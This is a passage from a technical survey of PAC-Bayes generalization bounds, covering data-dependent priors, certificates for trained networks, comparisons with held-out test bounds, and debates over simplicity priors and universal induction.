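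The same test identifies the training example in each pair, so a pooled prior also gives a large KL term here. Idan Attias and colleagues proved this in 2024 for a closely related problem with a linear loss. For every learner that reaches accuracy ε, some distribution makes the CMI at least about 1/ε², provided the dimension grows fast enough with n. The best learners need about 1/ε² examples, so their CMI grows in proportion to the sample size and the bound does not shrink as n increases.

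Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, avoid this by measuring the information in a compressed copy of the model. They project w onto a few random directions, add noise, and map the result back to the original space. Their bound on the average gap between training and true loss is the CMI term for the compressed copy plus the difference between the two models' average gaps. For the problem of Attias and colleagues, a single random direction is enough to show that the average gap is at most 8/√n for every algorithm, distribution and number of dimensions. They obtain the same rate for Livni's problem.

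With 1,000 examples, the limit of 8/√n is about 0.25, for a loss between −1 and 1. Because the loss is linear, apart from terms that don't affect the gap, random projection preserves the gap on average, so the compressed copy can be used as a stand-in. For a wider family of losses that need not be convex, the limit shrinks more slowly, at a rate of 1/n^(1/4). The result gives no new guarantee for the original problem because, as Livni notes, standard theory already limits the gap to about 1/√n for every vector of length at most 1, without any prior.

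## What is gained and lost by training the prior on part of the data?

Training the prior on some of the examples moves it close to the models that learning will produce, which can cut the KL term from thousands of nats to about one. But those examples then can't count toward the bound's training error or sample size. This method has given the smallest error bounds for neural networks trained on a single dataset, such as 1.6% on MNIST, though a held-out test set would usually have given a smaller bound.

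### The split

An engineer sets aside m of the n training examples and trains the prior on them. The other n − m examples form the certification sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

R(Q) ≤ r'(Q) + √( (KL(Q||P) + ln(2√(n − m)/δ)) / (2(n − m)) ),

where r'(Q) is the posterior's average error on the certification sample alone. Only the prior has to be independent of those n − m examples, so the posterior may still use all n.

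The table shows what this can do with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

| Use of the data | KL term (nats) | Examples in the bound | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior fixed without data | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.32 |
| Half the data train the prior | 20 | 5,000 | 0.053 |
| Half the data train the prior, and the posterior equals it | 0 | 5,000 | 0.028 |
| Half the data train one model, and Hoeffding's inequality tests it on the rest | – | 5,000 | 0.017 |

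Training the prior on half the data tightens the bound only if it more than halves the numerator under the root. That is easy when the numerator starts at 2,008 nats. Training the prior on 90% of the data tightens the bound only if the numerator falls by more than 90%.

The last two rows differ because the PAC-Bayes bound includes ln(2√(n − m)), which is part of what loosens the bound so that it holds for every posterior at once. A held-out test bound also loosens if the engineer uses the test to choose among models. Testing 100 models on the same 5,000 examples and keeping the best raises the margin from 0.017 to 0.028.

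With a KL term of 20, the margin is 3.6 percentage points larger than the held-out test's margin. The posterior therefore gives a better guarantee only if its error on the certification sample is at least 3.6 points lower than the error of the model trained on the other half.

### From support vector machines to networks

Amiran Ambroladze, Emilio Parrado-Hernández and John Shawe-Taylor proposed the split in 2006 for support vector machines, and published a longer study with Shiliang Sun in 2012. A linear classifier suits the method because a single weight vector describes it, and only the vector's direction affects the predictions. The posterior can be a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, centred on a multiple of that vector. Moving the centre farther from zero makes the Gaussian's noise matter less, which lowers the training error. If the prior has the same variance and is centred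 at zero, the KL term is half the squared distance from zero to the posterior's centre.

Suppose the posterior's centre has length 10 and there are 1,000 examples. The KL term is then 50 nats and the margin is 0.17. Now suppose a second classifier is trained on 500 of the examples, and the cosine of the angle between its direction and the first classifier's is 0.95. Centring the prior at length 10 along the second direction reduces the KL term to 5 nats and the margin to 0.11, even though only 500 examples remain in the bound.

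The gain nearly vanishes on an easier problem. If a centre with a squared length of 20 is enough, the same steps reduce the KL term from 10 nats to 1, but the margin falls only from 0.093 to 0.088. Wu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024) that Ambroladze and colleagues had already found in 2006 that giving up data to train the prior did not always improve the bound.

### When data beat the oracle prior

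The early work used data to approximate the oracle prior, the average posterior over all possible samples. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* proves that a prior trained on data can do better than the oracle prior itself. The proof uses a linear bound like Catoni's, with a constant β between 0 and 1 that the user fixes in advance. Let I be the average KL term under the oracle prior, and let I' be the average KL term under the best prior that may also depend on m of the examples. Using those m examples gives a smaller bound on average exactly when

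I/n − I'/(n − m) > 2(1 − β)·(excess error) + ln(1/δ)·m/(n(n − m)).

The left side is the reduction in KL per example. The excess error is the posterior's average error on the certification sample minus its average error on the whole sample, and it is zero if the m examples are a random subset. The last term reflects the smaller sample size and is usually tiny.

The left side can be positive only if the learner treats its examples unequally. I is the sum of the information each example adds about the final model, given the examples before it. Because the examples are independent, knowing more of them never reduces the information the next one adds. If the learner ignores the order of its examples, later examples therefore add at least as much as earlier ones, and the average over the last n − m is at least the average over all n. In that case, training the prior on a subset of the data cannot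 beat the oracle prior. It may still help in practice, because nobody knows the oracle prior.

Gradient descent treats examples unequally, because its early steps are often larger and affect all later steps. The paper models this with a toy problem. Each of 100 examples has a few coordinates that carry the label and 1,000 coordinates of noise. The learner passes through the examples once and adds each to its weights, with its sign set by the label and the t-th example scaled by 1/t. It then adds Gaussian noise to the weights. The first 24 examples contribute 98% of the variance that the sample adds to the weights on the noise coordinates.

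With the oracle prior, the average KL term is about 50 nats, or half a nat per example, and the average value of the bound is provably at least 1.1, which is vacuous. If the prior may depend on the first 24 examples, the KL term falls to about 1 nat for the remaining 76, and the bound to about 0.15. (The appendix gives the variance of the final noise as 4, but its formulas yield 1.1 only for a variance of 1, so the KL terms here assume that value.)

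The linear bound exaggerates the contrast between the two priors. The learner makes almost no training errors, so the binary KL form with the oracle prior gives an average limit on the error of at most 43%, slightly better than chance. With 24 examples used to train the prior, it gives about 9%. A held-out test gives a lower limit than either. The weights after 24 steps already classify almost perfectly, and if they make no mistakes on the other 76 examples, the test limits their error to 3.9%.

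### Certificates for trained networks

The same paper then applies the idea to SGD. The posterior was centred on the final weights of a network trained on all the data. The prior was centred on the weights from a second SGD run, which used only the first part of the data but had the same initial weights and the same order of examples. Sharing the start matters because two independent runs can end far apart even on identical data.

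Training the prior on part of the data gave a best bound of about 11% on MNIST, compared with the 46% that Zhou and colleagues had obtained by compression. On every network tested, the best bound came from a prior trained on some of the data. The bound loosened as SGD reduced the training error, which the paper attributes to variation in the final weights that could not be predicted from the shorter run used to train the prior.

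The experimenters also tested how much a better approximation to the oracle prior would help. They completed the shorter run with fresh examples that the posterior never saw, so that its final weights had the same distribution as the posterior's centre. Once the prior had about 40% of the training data, the fresh examples brought it no closer to the posterior.

Minimising the bound directly gives smaller certificates than certifying the solution SGD found. For a fully connected MNIST network with two hidden layers of 600 units, a prior centred on random weights gave an average bound of 30.3% and a test error of 11.6%. When the prior was trained on 70% of the data, the bound fell to 3.1% and the test error to 2.2%. On CIFAR-10, a network with 270,000 weights had a bound of about 23% and a test error of about 20%, compared with a test error of 16% for the same network trained by ordinary SGD.

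The 30.3% figure conflicts with a 2019 paper by Rivasplata and two co-authors, which reported a bound of 2.3% on MNIST, also with a prior centred on random weights. *On the role of data* reports that its authors could not reproduce the 2.3% bound, even after corresponding with the 2019 team. Later work by a team that included Rivasplata also supports the higher figure, obtaining 32.1% with such a prior on a smaller network.

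Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, improved on these certificates with better training objectives. Dziugaite and Roy's original objective was based on the square-root form, which is loose when the error is small. One of the replacements uses the inequality kl(q||p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p) for p > q. If B is the right-hand side of the binary KL form, this gives

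R(Q) ≤ ( √(r(Q) + B/2) + √(B/2) )².

With 5,000 examples, a KL term of 20 and a training error of 2%, the square-root form bounds the true error at 7.3%, this formula at 4.2% and the exact binary KL form at 3.9%. Unlike the exact form, this formula is easy to minimise by gradient descent. After training, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues computed the final certificate with the exact form.

In "Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks" (2021), Pérez-Ortiz et al. used priors that were networks trained in the usual way on part of the data. Their smallest certificate on MNIST was 1.55%, with a convolutional network. On CIFAR-10 it was 16.7%, with a 15-layer network whose prior was trained on 70% of the data. They call the approach "self-certified learning" because it uses the same data to train and certify the model.

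In *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) varied the share of the data used to train the prior for each of six datasets. The table shows two of them, MNIST and Spambase, a small collection of emails with about 3,700 training examples.

| Share of data for the prior | Spambase certificate | Spambase test error | MNIST certificate | MNIST test error |
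|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.5% | 40.6% | 32.1% | 22.0% |
| 10% | 21.3% | 15.3% | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| 25% | 19.7% | 13.3% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 12.7% | 6.5% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| 75% | 14.4% | 5.6% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 18.2% | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

On Spambase, the certificate is smallest when half the data is used to train the prior. With 90%, the network is about as accurate, but the certificate is larger because fewer than 400 emails remain to compute it. On MNIST, 90% still leaves 6,000 images, so the certificate keeps shrinking up to that point.

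These figures are slightly optimistic. The experimenters tried many settings of the prior's spread and training and kept the run with the smallest certificate, but the paper mentions no union bound over those choices. A union bound over the 144 combinations in their grid that affect the prior would add about 5 nats, raising the certificate by about 0.1 points on MNIST and less than one point on Spambase.

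### Updating the prior in stages

Ordinary splitting loses some of the information the data provide about the prior. The bound counts only the examples left over, whether the prior was trained on 50 examples or 50,000. A Bayesian can process data in batches and use each posterior as the next prior, but this brings no benefit in a standard PAC-Bayes bound, which counts only the examples in the last batch.

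Wu and colleagues remove this limitation by splitting the posterior's error into two parts. If π is a prior trained on the first batch and γ is a number between 0 and 1, then

R(Q) = [ R(Q) − γR(π) ] + γR(π).

To bound R(π), they treat π as a posterior relative to an earlier prior that saw no data. A posterior may depend on any of the examples, so this bound uses all n of them, including those that trained π. To bound the difference in brackets, they use π as the prior and only the examples that π has not seen. With more than two batches, they apply the same step to R(π) and repeat it until they reach the prior that saw no data.

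The difference in brackets is easier to estimate than R(Q) when π predicts well, because the errors of the two predictors partly cancel. For each example, the method draws one model from Q and one from π. With γ = 1/2, the first model's loss minus half the second's is −1/2, 0, 1/2 or 1. Wu and colleagues rewrite this as a sum of three binary variables and apply the binary KL form to each.

They trained a network on MNIST in eight stages, with γ = 1/2 throughout.

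| Stage | Images used for training so far | KL term for this stage (nats) | Limit on true error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 469 | 540 | 61.2% | 53.2% |
| 2 | 938 | 1,850 | 42.1% | 21.5% |
| 3 | 1,875 | 770 | 33.6% | 14.6% |
| 4 | 3,750 | 290 | 26.7% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 7,500 | 110 | 21.7% | 11.1% |
| 6 | 15,000 | 50 | 18.5% | 10.4% |
| 7 | 30,000 | 40 | 16.6% | 9.9% |
| 8 | 60,000 | 20 | 15.8% | 9.7% |

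*Results from Wu and colleagues. The KL terms are approximate.*

Most of the movement away from the initial prior happens in the early stages, where it loosens the final bound least. Each later stage halves the contribution of the earlier bounds, so the 61.2% bound from stage 1 adds only half a percentage point to the final one. The early bounds also use nearly all 60,000 images, which reduces the effect of large KL terms.

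Wu and colleagues compared this with other priors, using the same kind of network and half the data wherever a prior needed training.

| Method | MNIST bound | MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST bound | Fashion-MNIST test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior without data | 45.7% | 33.5% | 46.4% | 38.4% |
| Prior trained on half the data | 40.8% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 41.3% |
| The same, bounding the difference from a reference model | 19.2% | 15.1% | 34.2% | 28.5% |
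| Two stages | 32.1% | 13.9% | 40.4% | 26.6% |
| Eight stages | 15.8% | 9.7% | 24.2% | 19.2% |

The method in the third row comes from a 2019 paper by Zakaria Mhammedi, Peter Grünwald and Benjamin Guedj. It trains one reference model on the first half of the data, bounds that model's error with an ordinary test on the second half, and uses the PAC-Bayes bound only for the difference in error between the posterior and the reference model. The recursive bound is looser than this one with two stages and becomes tighter only with more stages.

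The comparison holds only within this experiment. With a prior trained on half of MNIST, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained a certificate of 2.8% for a fully connected network, while Wu and colleagues obtained 40.8% with the same method. Wu and colleagues' network had a test error of 37%, so their certificate was weak because of how they trained the network. These results don't show how much recursion would add to a well-trained prior, which leaves less for later stages to improve.

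### Is this better than a held-out test?

In the eight-stage experiment, the posterior had seen only 30,000 images after stage 7 and had a test error of 9.9%. If its error rate had been the same on the other 30,000, a held-out test would have limited its true error to about 10.3%, while the recursive bound was 15.8%. The last stage lowered the test error by 0.2 points, far less than the gap of about 5.5 points between the two bounds.

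Picard-Weibel and colleagues made this comparison for 14 certificates from the two papers by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. For each, they took the network at the centre of the prior, which was trained on only part of the data, and calculated the guarantee that a held-out test on the certification sample would have given.

| Dataset | PAC-Bayes certificate | Held-out limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 14.0% | 9.4% |
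| Bioresponse | 31.8% | 29.1% |
| Electricity | 22.3% | 22.9% |
| Mammography | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, half the data for the prior | 29.0% | 25.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% for the prior | 16.7% | 15.6% |

*Eight of the 14 cases, at 96.5% confidence.*

The held-out limit was smaller in 13 of the 14 cases, all but Electricity. The limits are reconstructions, because Picard-Weibel and colleagues treated each network's error on the usual test set as if it came from the certification sample. They also appear to count 60,000 training images in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000, but correcting this would change the limits by less than 0.1 points.

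The posteriors were very close to their priors. On the six datasets in the 2021 paper, the KL terms of the certificates in this comparison ranged from about 0.01 to 1.4 nats, while the term ln(2√n/δ) was between 8 and 9.5 nats. The certificates were therefore close to ordinary test bounds with a larger overhead. They also had to account for the noise that the posterior adds to the weights and the error in estimating the noisy network's performance from a finite number of random draws.

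The PAC-Bayes bound won on Electricity because training the posterior improved the network there. The network at the centre of the posterior had a test error of 20.3%, compared with 22.1% at the centre of the prior, and the KL divergence between the two distributions was about 1 nat. A small KL term alone therefore doesn't prove that the posterior learned nothing. In most of the other cases, the central network improved by a few tenths of a point or got slightly worse.

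Two of the people who introduced the method have since reached a similar conclusion. In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates for neural networks*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) leave data-dependent priors out of their study. They write that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, the approach becomes equivalent to a train-test split "with the added complexity of the PAC-Bayes framework". They instead return to priors centred on random weights and try to improve the bounds and the training objectives.

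### Small samples

The case for PAC-Bayes should be strongest when data are scarce, because holding out a test set then harms training the most. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* tests this on randomly generated two-class problems with one-dimensional inputs and 30 to 60 examples each. To try to make each kind of bound tight, the paper trains neural networks on 80,000 such problems to choose the prior, the posterior and the shape of the bound. It then measures the average bound on 1,024 new problems.

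With 30 examples, the best PAC-Bayes bounds used 12 to train the prior and 18 to compute the bound. They were slightly smaller than any held-out bound in the Chernoff form, which is the binary KL form for a single model, without the KL term or ln(2√n). However, held-out bounds based on the exact binomial distribution of the number of mistakes were the smallest of all.

If a predictor makes one mistake on 18 certification examples and the confidence level is 90%, as in the experiment, the exact binomial calculation limits the true error to 20% and the Chernoff form to 24%. The binary KL form of the PAC-Bayes bound gives 35%, even when the posterior equals the prior and the KL term is zero.

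The paper also proves that the standard proof technique cannot produce a bound that is smaller on average than the binary KL form with the ln(2√n) term removed. It is not known whether that smaller version is always valid. Even if it is, when the posterior equals the prior it only matches the Chernoff form, so matching the exact binomial test would take a different kind of proof.

The test-set learner had the better guarantee but the worse predictor. When both methods used 12 examples for the first stage, its true error was roughly double that of the PAC-Bayes learner, which then trained on the other 18. Someone who must promise a regulator a low error rate would prefer the test-set method, while someone who wants the most accurate predictor and will accept a looser guarantee would prefer PAC-Bayes.

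### The case for keeping the PAC-Bayes bound

Using all the data for training also helps on some larger problems. On CIFAR-10, the central network of the 15-layer prior had a test error of 16.9% after training on half the data and 14.9% after training on 70%, which added 10,000 images. An engineer who relies on a held-out test either gives up some accuracy in this way or retrains on all the data and ends up with a final network that the test doesn't cover.

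However, the extra examples can change the posterior little if it has to stay within a nat or so of the prior in KL divergence, even though it can train on all of them. García-Pérez and colleagues report that the posteriors on CIFAR-10 performed no better than their priors. An engineer can also hold out fewer examples. If 5,000 of the 50,000 images are held out and the error on them is 15%, the true error is at most about 16.3% at 95% confidence, and 90% of the data remain for training.

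*On the role of data* instead defends these bounds as a way to study why a classifier generalizes. It concedes that anyone who only wants the tightest limit on a classifier's error should train on most of the data and test on the small remainder, but such a test "merely certifies that a learned classifier generalizes". A PAC-Bayes bound depends on the learning process through the KL term. If the KL term is small, the first part of the data nearly determined the weights that SGD reached on all of it, and researchers can study this stability as a property of the algorithm and the data.

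Picard-Weibel and colleagues object that the resulting bound records good generalisation without explaining it. The prior must already do well on examples it has not seen, and the bound does not explain why it does. This objection grows stronger as the prior is trained on more of the data. If a network's prior was trained on 90% of the images, the KL term can at most explain why training on the last 10% did no harm.

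In the toy problem with 100 examples, the small KL term explains why the last 76 examples barely changed the weights, but not why the first 24 were enough to learn the task. They were enough because the problem was built so that the useful coordinates add up from one example to the next while the noise largely cancels. To represent this knowledge without seeing any examples, a prior would have to put high probability on weights that use those few coordinates.

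## Does the theory say which models a prior should favour?

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for every prior that is independent of the sample, so the theorem gives no reason to choose one prior over another. If we knew the data distribution, we could work out the oracle prior for a given learning algorithm, but learning would then be largely unnecessary. Any reason to expect some models to fit better than others must come from outside the theorem. Many researchers appeal to simplicity, but they disagree about how much it explains.

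### A small gap is not a small error

The bound limits the gap between training error and true error, but it doesn't guarantee that the models a prior favours will have low training error. If a prior gives some rule probability 2^(−20), and the rule labels all 10,000 training examples correctly, the square-root form limits its true error to 3.3% at 95% confidence. We could build a second prior, also before seeing the data, by picking a random half of the possible inputs and reversing every model's answers on them. The reversed rule has probability 2^(−20) under the second prior, so the limit on its gap is also 3.3 points, but it is wrong on about half the training examples. Both bounds are valid, and we need the labels to tell which prior was the better guess.

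Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland make the same point about older theory in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Reversing the answers of every model in a class on a fixed set of inputs doesn't change the class's VC dimension, so a class of smooth rules and its scrambled copy have the same guarantee.

### Nineteen points

No-free-lunch theorems show that no learner beats guessing on average over all possible problems. Ebtekar and colleagues give a version that needs only counting. An unknown function maps each integer from 0 to 18 to an integer in the same range, and the learner sees that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The other 16 inputs could have any outputs, so 19^16 functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the observations. Exactly one in 19 of these functions maps 0 to 0, one in 19 maps 0 to 1, and so on. If all functions are equally likely,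 the observations carry no information about the outputs for the other inputs.

The PAC-Bayes bound leads to the same conclusion. Under a uniform prior over all functions, each new input whose label the posterior has to match adds ln 19 nats to the KL term. If the n inputs in the sample are all different, the KL term is n·ln 19, and the binary KL form of the bound can't guarantee a true error below 18/19, the error of a random guess.

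Most people would guess that the function is f₁(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. But f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taken modulo 19, also fits, and it sends 0 to 9. A uniform prior over the 361 straight lines gives f₁ a KL term of 5.9 nats. A uniform prior over the 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b gives f₂ the same KL term, even though there are 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less.

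Which class is better depends on the true function. A straight line and a member of the cubic class agree on at most three of the 19 inputs. If the true function is f₁ and all inputs are equally likely, every member of the cubic class is wrong at least 84% of the time. If the true function is f₂, the same holds for every straight line. With 20 random examples, a uniform prior over the right class bounds the correct function's error at 43% with 95% confidence. No function in the wrong class is accurate enough to be worth certifying.

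The cubic class looks like cheating because Ebtekar and colleagues built it from the three observations, and the independence condition rules it out for that reason. But someone who had happened to write down the same class before seeing the data could use it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, discusses a similar puzzle, in which someone sees the data and then names a class containing only one model, which fits perfectly. He attributes the puzzle to a misunderstanding of what such guarantees cover.

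A low degree is not always a good sign either. The function that is 0 for inputs up to 9 and 10 for all others is easy to describe, but it is zero at ten inputs, so a polynomial that computes it must have degree at least ten.

### Learning the preference from experience

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that justifying our preference for straight lines by their past success only raises the same question again. We can treat each past problem as an input and the function that solved it as the output. The same count then applies, so after any number of solved problems, every possible function for the next problem fits the record equally well.

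In one model of evolution, each creature in an infinite population has a fixed function from inputs to outputs, and it survives a day only if it gives the right output for that day's input. After three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors are right about those three. If the initial population was spread evenly over all functions, only one survivor in 19 gives the right output for a new input. A population that started with more creatures computing simple functions would do better if the true function was simple, but that preference would already have been in the initial population.

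In Amit and Meir's meta-learning bound, the hyper-prior is the initial preference, and the theorem also assumes that new tasks come from the same source as old ones. The bound is valid, but it doesn't explain why the tasks resemble one another.

The count treats all functions as equally likely, which hardly anyone believes about the real world. It therefore shows only that a learner needs some preference that doesn't come from its data, not that learning must fail.

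### Why "prefer simple models" is not enough

Every prior corresponds to a code, so every prior favours models that are simple in its own code. In a language with a short name for x³ − 4x², f₂ is about as simple as f₁.

The margin in the bound depends on how few models share the probability, not on how simple they look. Suppose that, before seeing any data, we create 1,024 functions by choosing the output for every possible input with a coin toss, and give each function probability 1/1,024. With 10,000 examples, the margin for each is 0.028, the same as for 1,024 functions with ten-bit descriptions. Sterkenburg cites Daniel Herrmann's 2020 paper *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor: Probably Approximately Incorrect* among the works showing that nobody had yet derived a justification for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simplicity, from learning theory.

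Using only universal programming languages, which can express any program, helps only in part. Any such language can express an interpreter for any other, so the lengths of a model's shortest descriptions in two languages differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the model. But the constant, in bits, can be larger than the number of training examples. Suppose a model has no training errors on 10,000 examples and a 100-bit description in one language, while the other language also needs a 10,000-bit interpreter. The binary KL form of the bound then limits the error to 0.8% with the first language and 50% with the second.

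The same interpreter would make no visible difference with a trillion tokens of training text, so the choice of language matters most when data are scarce. But for any fixed sample size, someone could design a language with a larger constant. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* notes that the difference between two languages for a particular sequence can be "literally anything".

### Universal induction and its critics

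Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend Solomonoff's universal prior as a "gold standard" for learning. The main argument for it concerns prediction. Suppose we predict a sequence bit by bit, and our loss at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability we gave to the bit that came up. If we mix many predictors and give one of them weight w, our total loss on any sequence is at most ln(1/w) above that predictor's. Solomonoff's mixture includes every computable predictor, so its total loss exceeds that of any one of them by at most a constant.

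Sterkenburg objects that this argument doesn't depend on simplicity. The guarantee holds because every predictor has a positive weight, whether or not shorter programs have larger weights. Solomonoff's mixture is also uncomputable, and any computable predictor counts as an approximation to it for some choice of universal language, so the advice to approximate it rules out no computable predictor. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, adds that different computable approximations don't always converge to the same predictions. Defenders must therefore either give up that convergence or accept an ideal that can't be computed.

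Not all of these objections affect PAC-Bayes bounds, which can use any code length in place of the uncomputable shortest one. The choice of language still matters because it changes the value of the bound.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity has no absolute meaning and propose accessibility instead. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who knows where to find a copy needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". They model everything a person or program can already access as a store of data attached to a universal computer, and call this an "information vantage point". Their prior favours short programs that may read from the store. The store can also include programming languages, which makes the choice of language less important.

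It has been proved that a rival can predict much better than this ideal predictor only if its code contains information about the data that the store lacks, and that a short program cannot be expected to create such information. The ideal predictor may still predict badly, but nobody starting from the same information could write a much better one.

This is a better argument than an appeal to simplicity, but it has limits as a guide to choosing a prior:

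- The theorem covers only the logarithmic loss. For error rates, which most certificates bound, Ebtekar and colleagues describe a sequence on which the ideal predictor gets every bit wrong, while one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time. They doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally.
- The guarantee includes a constant that depends on the underlying computer. They suggest agreeing on a minimal one, but Sterkenburg suspects that arguments for a "most natural" machine are really arguments for a particular bias.
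- A store that contains a copy of the web would contain many public benchmarks, so a prior that used it would not be independent of those samples.

### What learning theory does support

Sterkenburg's own argument is that if we want training error to be a reliable guide to true error, whatever the data distribution, we must choose from a class of models with limited capacity, as measured by its VC dimension. This gives a reason to keep the class simple without assuming that the truth is simple. Simplicity here is a property of the class, not of any one model. For example, the functions sin(αx) have a single parameter α, but as a class they have infinite VC dimension, because they can fit any labelling of some arbitrarily large sets of points.

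On its own, this advice would lead to a class with one model and nothing to learn. Sterkenburg therefore turns to structural risk minimisation, a method that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed in the 1970s. We list a sequence of classes before seeing the data and give each a weight w, with the weights adding up to at most one. We then choose the model that minimises the training error plus a penalty of roughly

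√((VC dimension + ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ))/n).

If each class contains a single model, the VC dimension is zero and w is the prior probability P(h). The method therefore generalises the PAC-Bayes bound for one model and has the same limitation. If we give linear and quadratic separators weight 1/2 each, we get a stronger guarantee than from the quadratic class alone when a linear separator is best. Otherwise the guarantee is slightly weaker, because the penalty includes an extra ln 2. Sterkenburg says the theory can't tell us how to divide up the models or which weights to use.

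In PAC-Bayes terms, his argument is a reason to concentrate the prior, but not on any particular models. It does give a way to recognise a bad choice. If the prior favours the wrong models, the training error or the KL term will be large, which makes the bound large, so people can see the problem before they rely on the model.

### A flexible class with a soft preference

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, is more optimistic. He recommends a very flexible class of models with a "soft inductive bias", a preference among models that doesn't exclude any. His main example is a polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty on its coefficients that increases with the power of x. It fits simple data with a simple curve and complicated data with a more complicated one, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. Neural networks can do the same, which researchers had treated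 as a mystery. In another experiment, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as an ordinary polynomial of degree 2 or 15 at every sample size and on every problem he tried.

Wilson argues that PAC-Bayes bounds already describe this behaviour, because they depend on the prior probability of the chosen model and not on the size of the class. He cites an upper bound of 16.6% on the error of a CIFAR-10 classifier as evidence that such bounds can be tight, but the prior for that bound was trained on part of CIFAR-10. The same team's bound was more than three times as large with a prior that used no data, so a preference fixed in advance explains much less than the 16.6% figure suggests.

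Wilson's answer to the no-free-lunch theorems is that they average over all possible datasets, while real data have structure. He cites work by Micah Goldblum and colleagues, who argue that neural networks and real-world data share a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity. As further evidence, he points out that transformers have replaced specialised models in many fields, and that a language model trained only to continue text can compete with purpose-built systems at forecasting time series.

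Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute the shared bias, but they ask what the complexity is relative to, and why we should expect the match to continue. They say past success can't answer the second question. The forecasting example also fits their account, since a model trained on a large amount of text may base its forecasts on information from that text rather than on a preference built into its architecture.

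### What evidence would separate these views

Experiments can't justify an initial preference for some models over others, because their results are also only evidence about past problems. They can show which account better describes current learning algorithms.

One could test this by fixing several priors with different notions of simplicity and computing certificates on tasks from unrelated fields. Wilson's view would gain support if one prior did best on almost every task, while a ranking that changed from field to field would support Sterkenburg's advice to ask which data each bias suits. The test wouldn't require an agreed definition of simplicity, because Picard-Weibel and colleagues proved that the best bound depends only on how the prior distributes training error.

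The evidence is mixed. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels of photographs, the convolutional network lost its advantage over the fully connected one, but Wilson's claim is about naturally occurring data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard and colleagues, 2023) uses a bound that is smaller when the learner's bias matches the data. It supports a match on the problems studied, but not the idea that one bias matches every problem.

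A second test would measure how much of a prior's success comes from information and how much from architecture. Lotfi and colleagues got a much smaller CIFAR-10 bound by pretraining on ImageNet. This fits the emphasis Ebtekar and colleagues place on what a learner already has access to. They also call for studies of the bias that networks have before training.

One suggestion is that leading AI systems roughly approximate universal induction. Testing this would require fixing the reference computer, the store of information and a limit on computing time in advance, because otherwise any system would qualify. Evidence against the claim would be a short program that used the same store, stayed well within the time limit and predicted new data much better than the system did.
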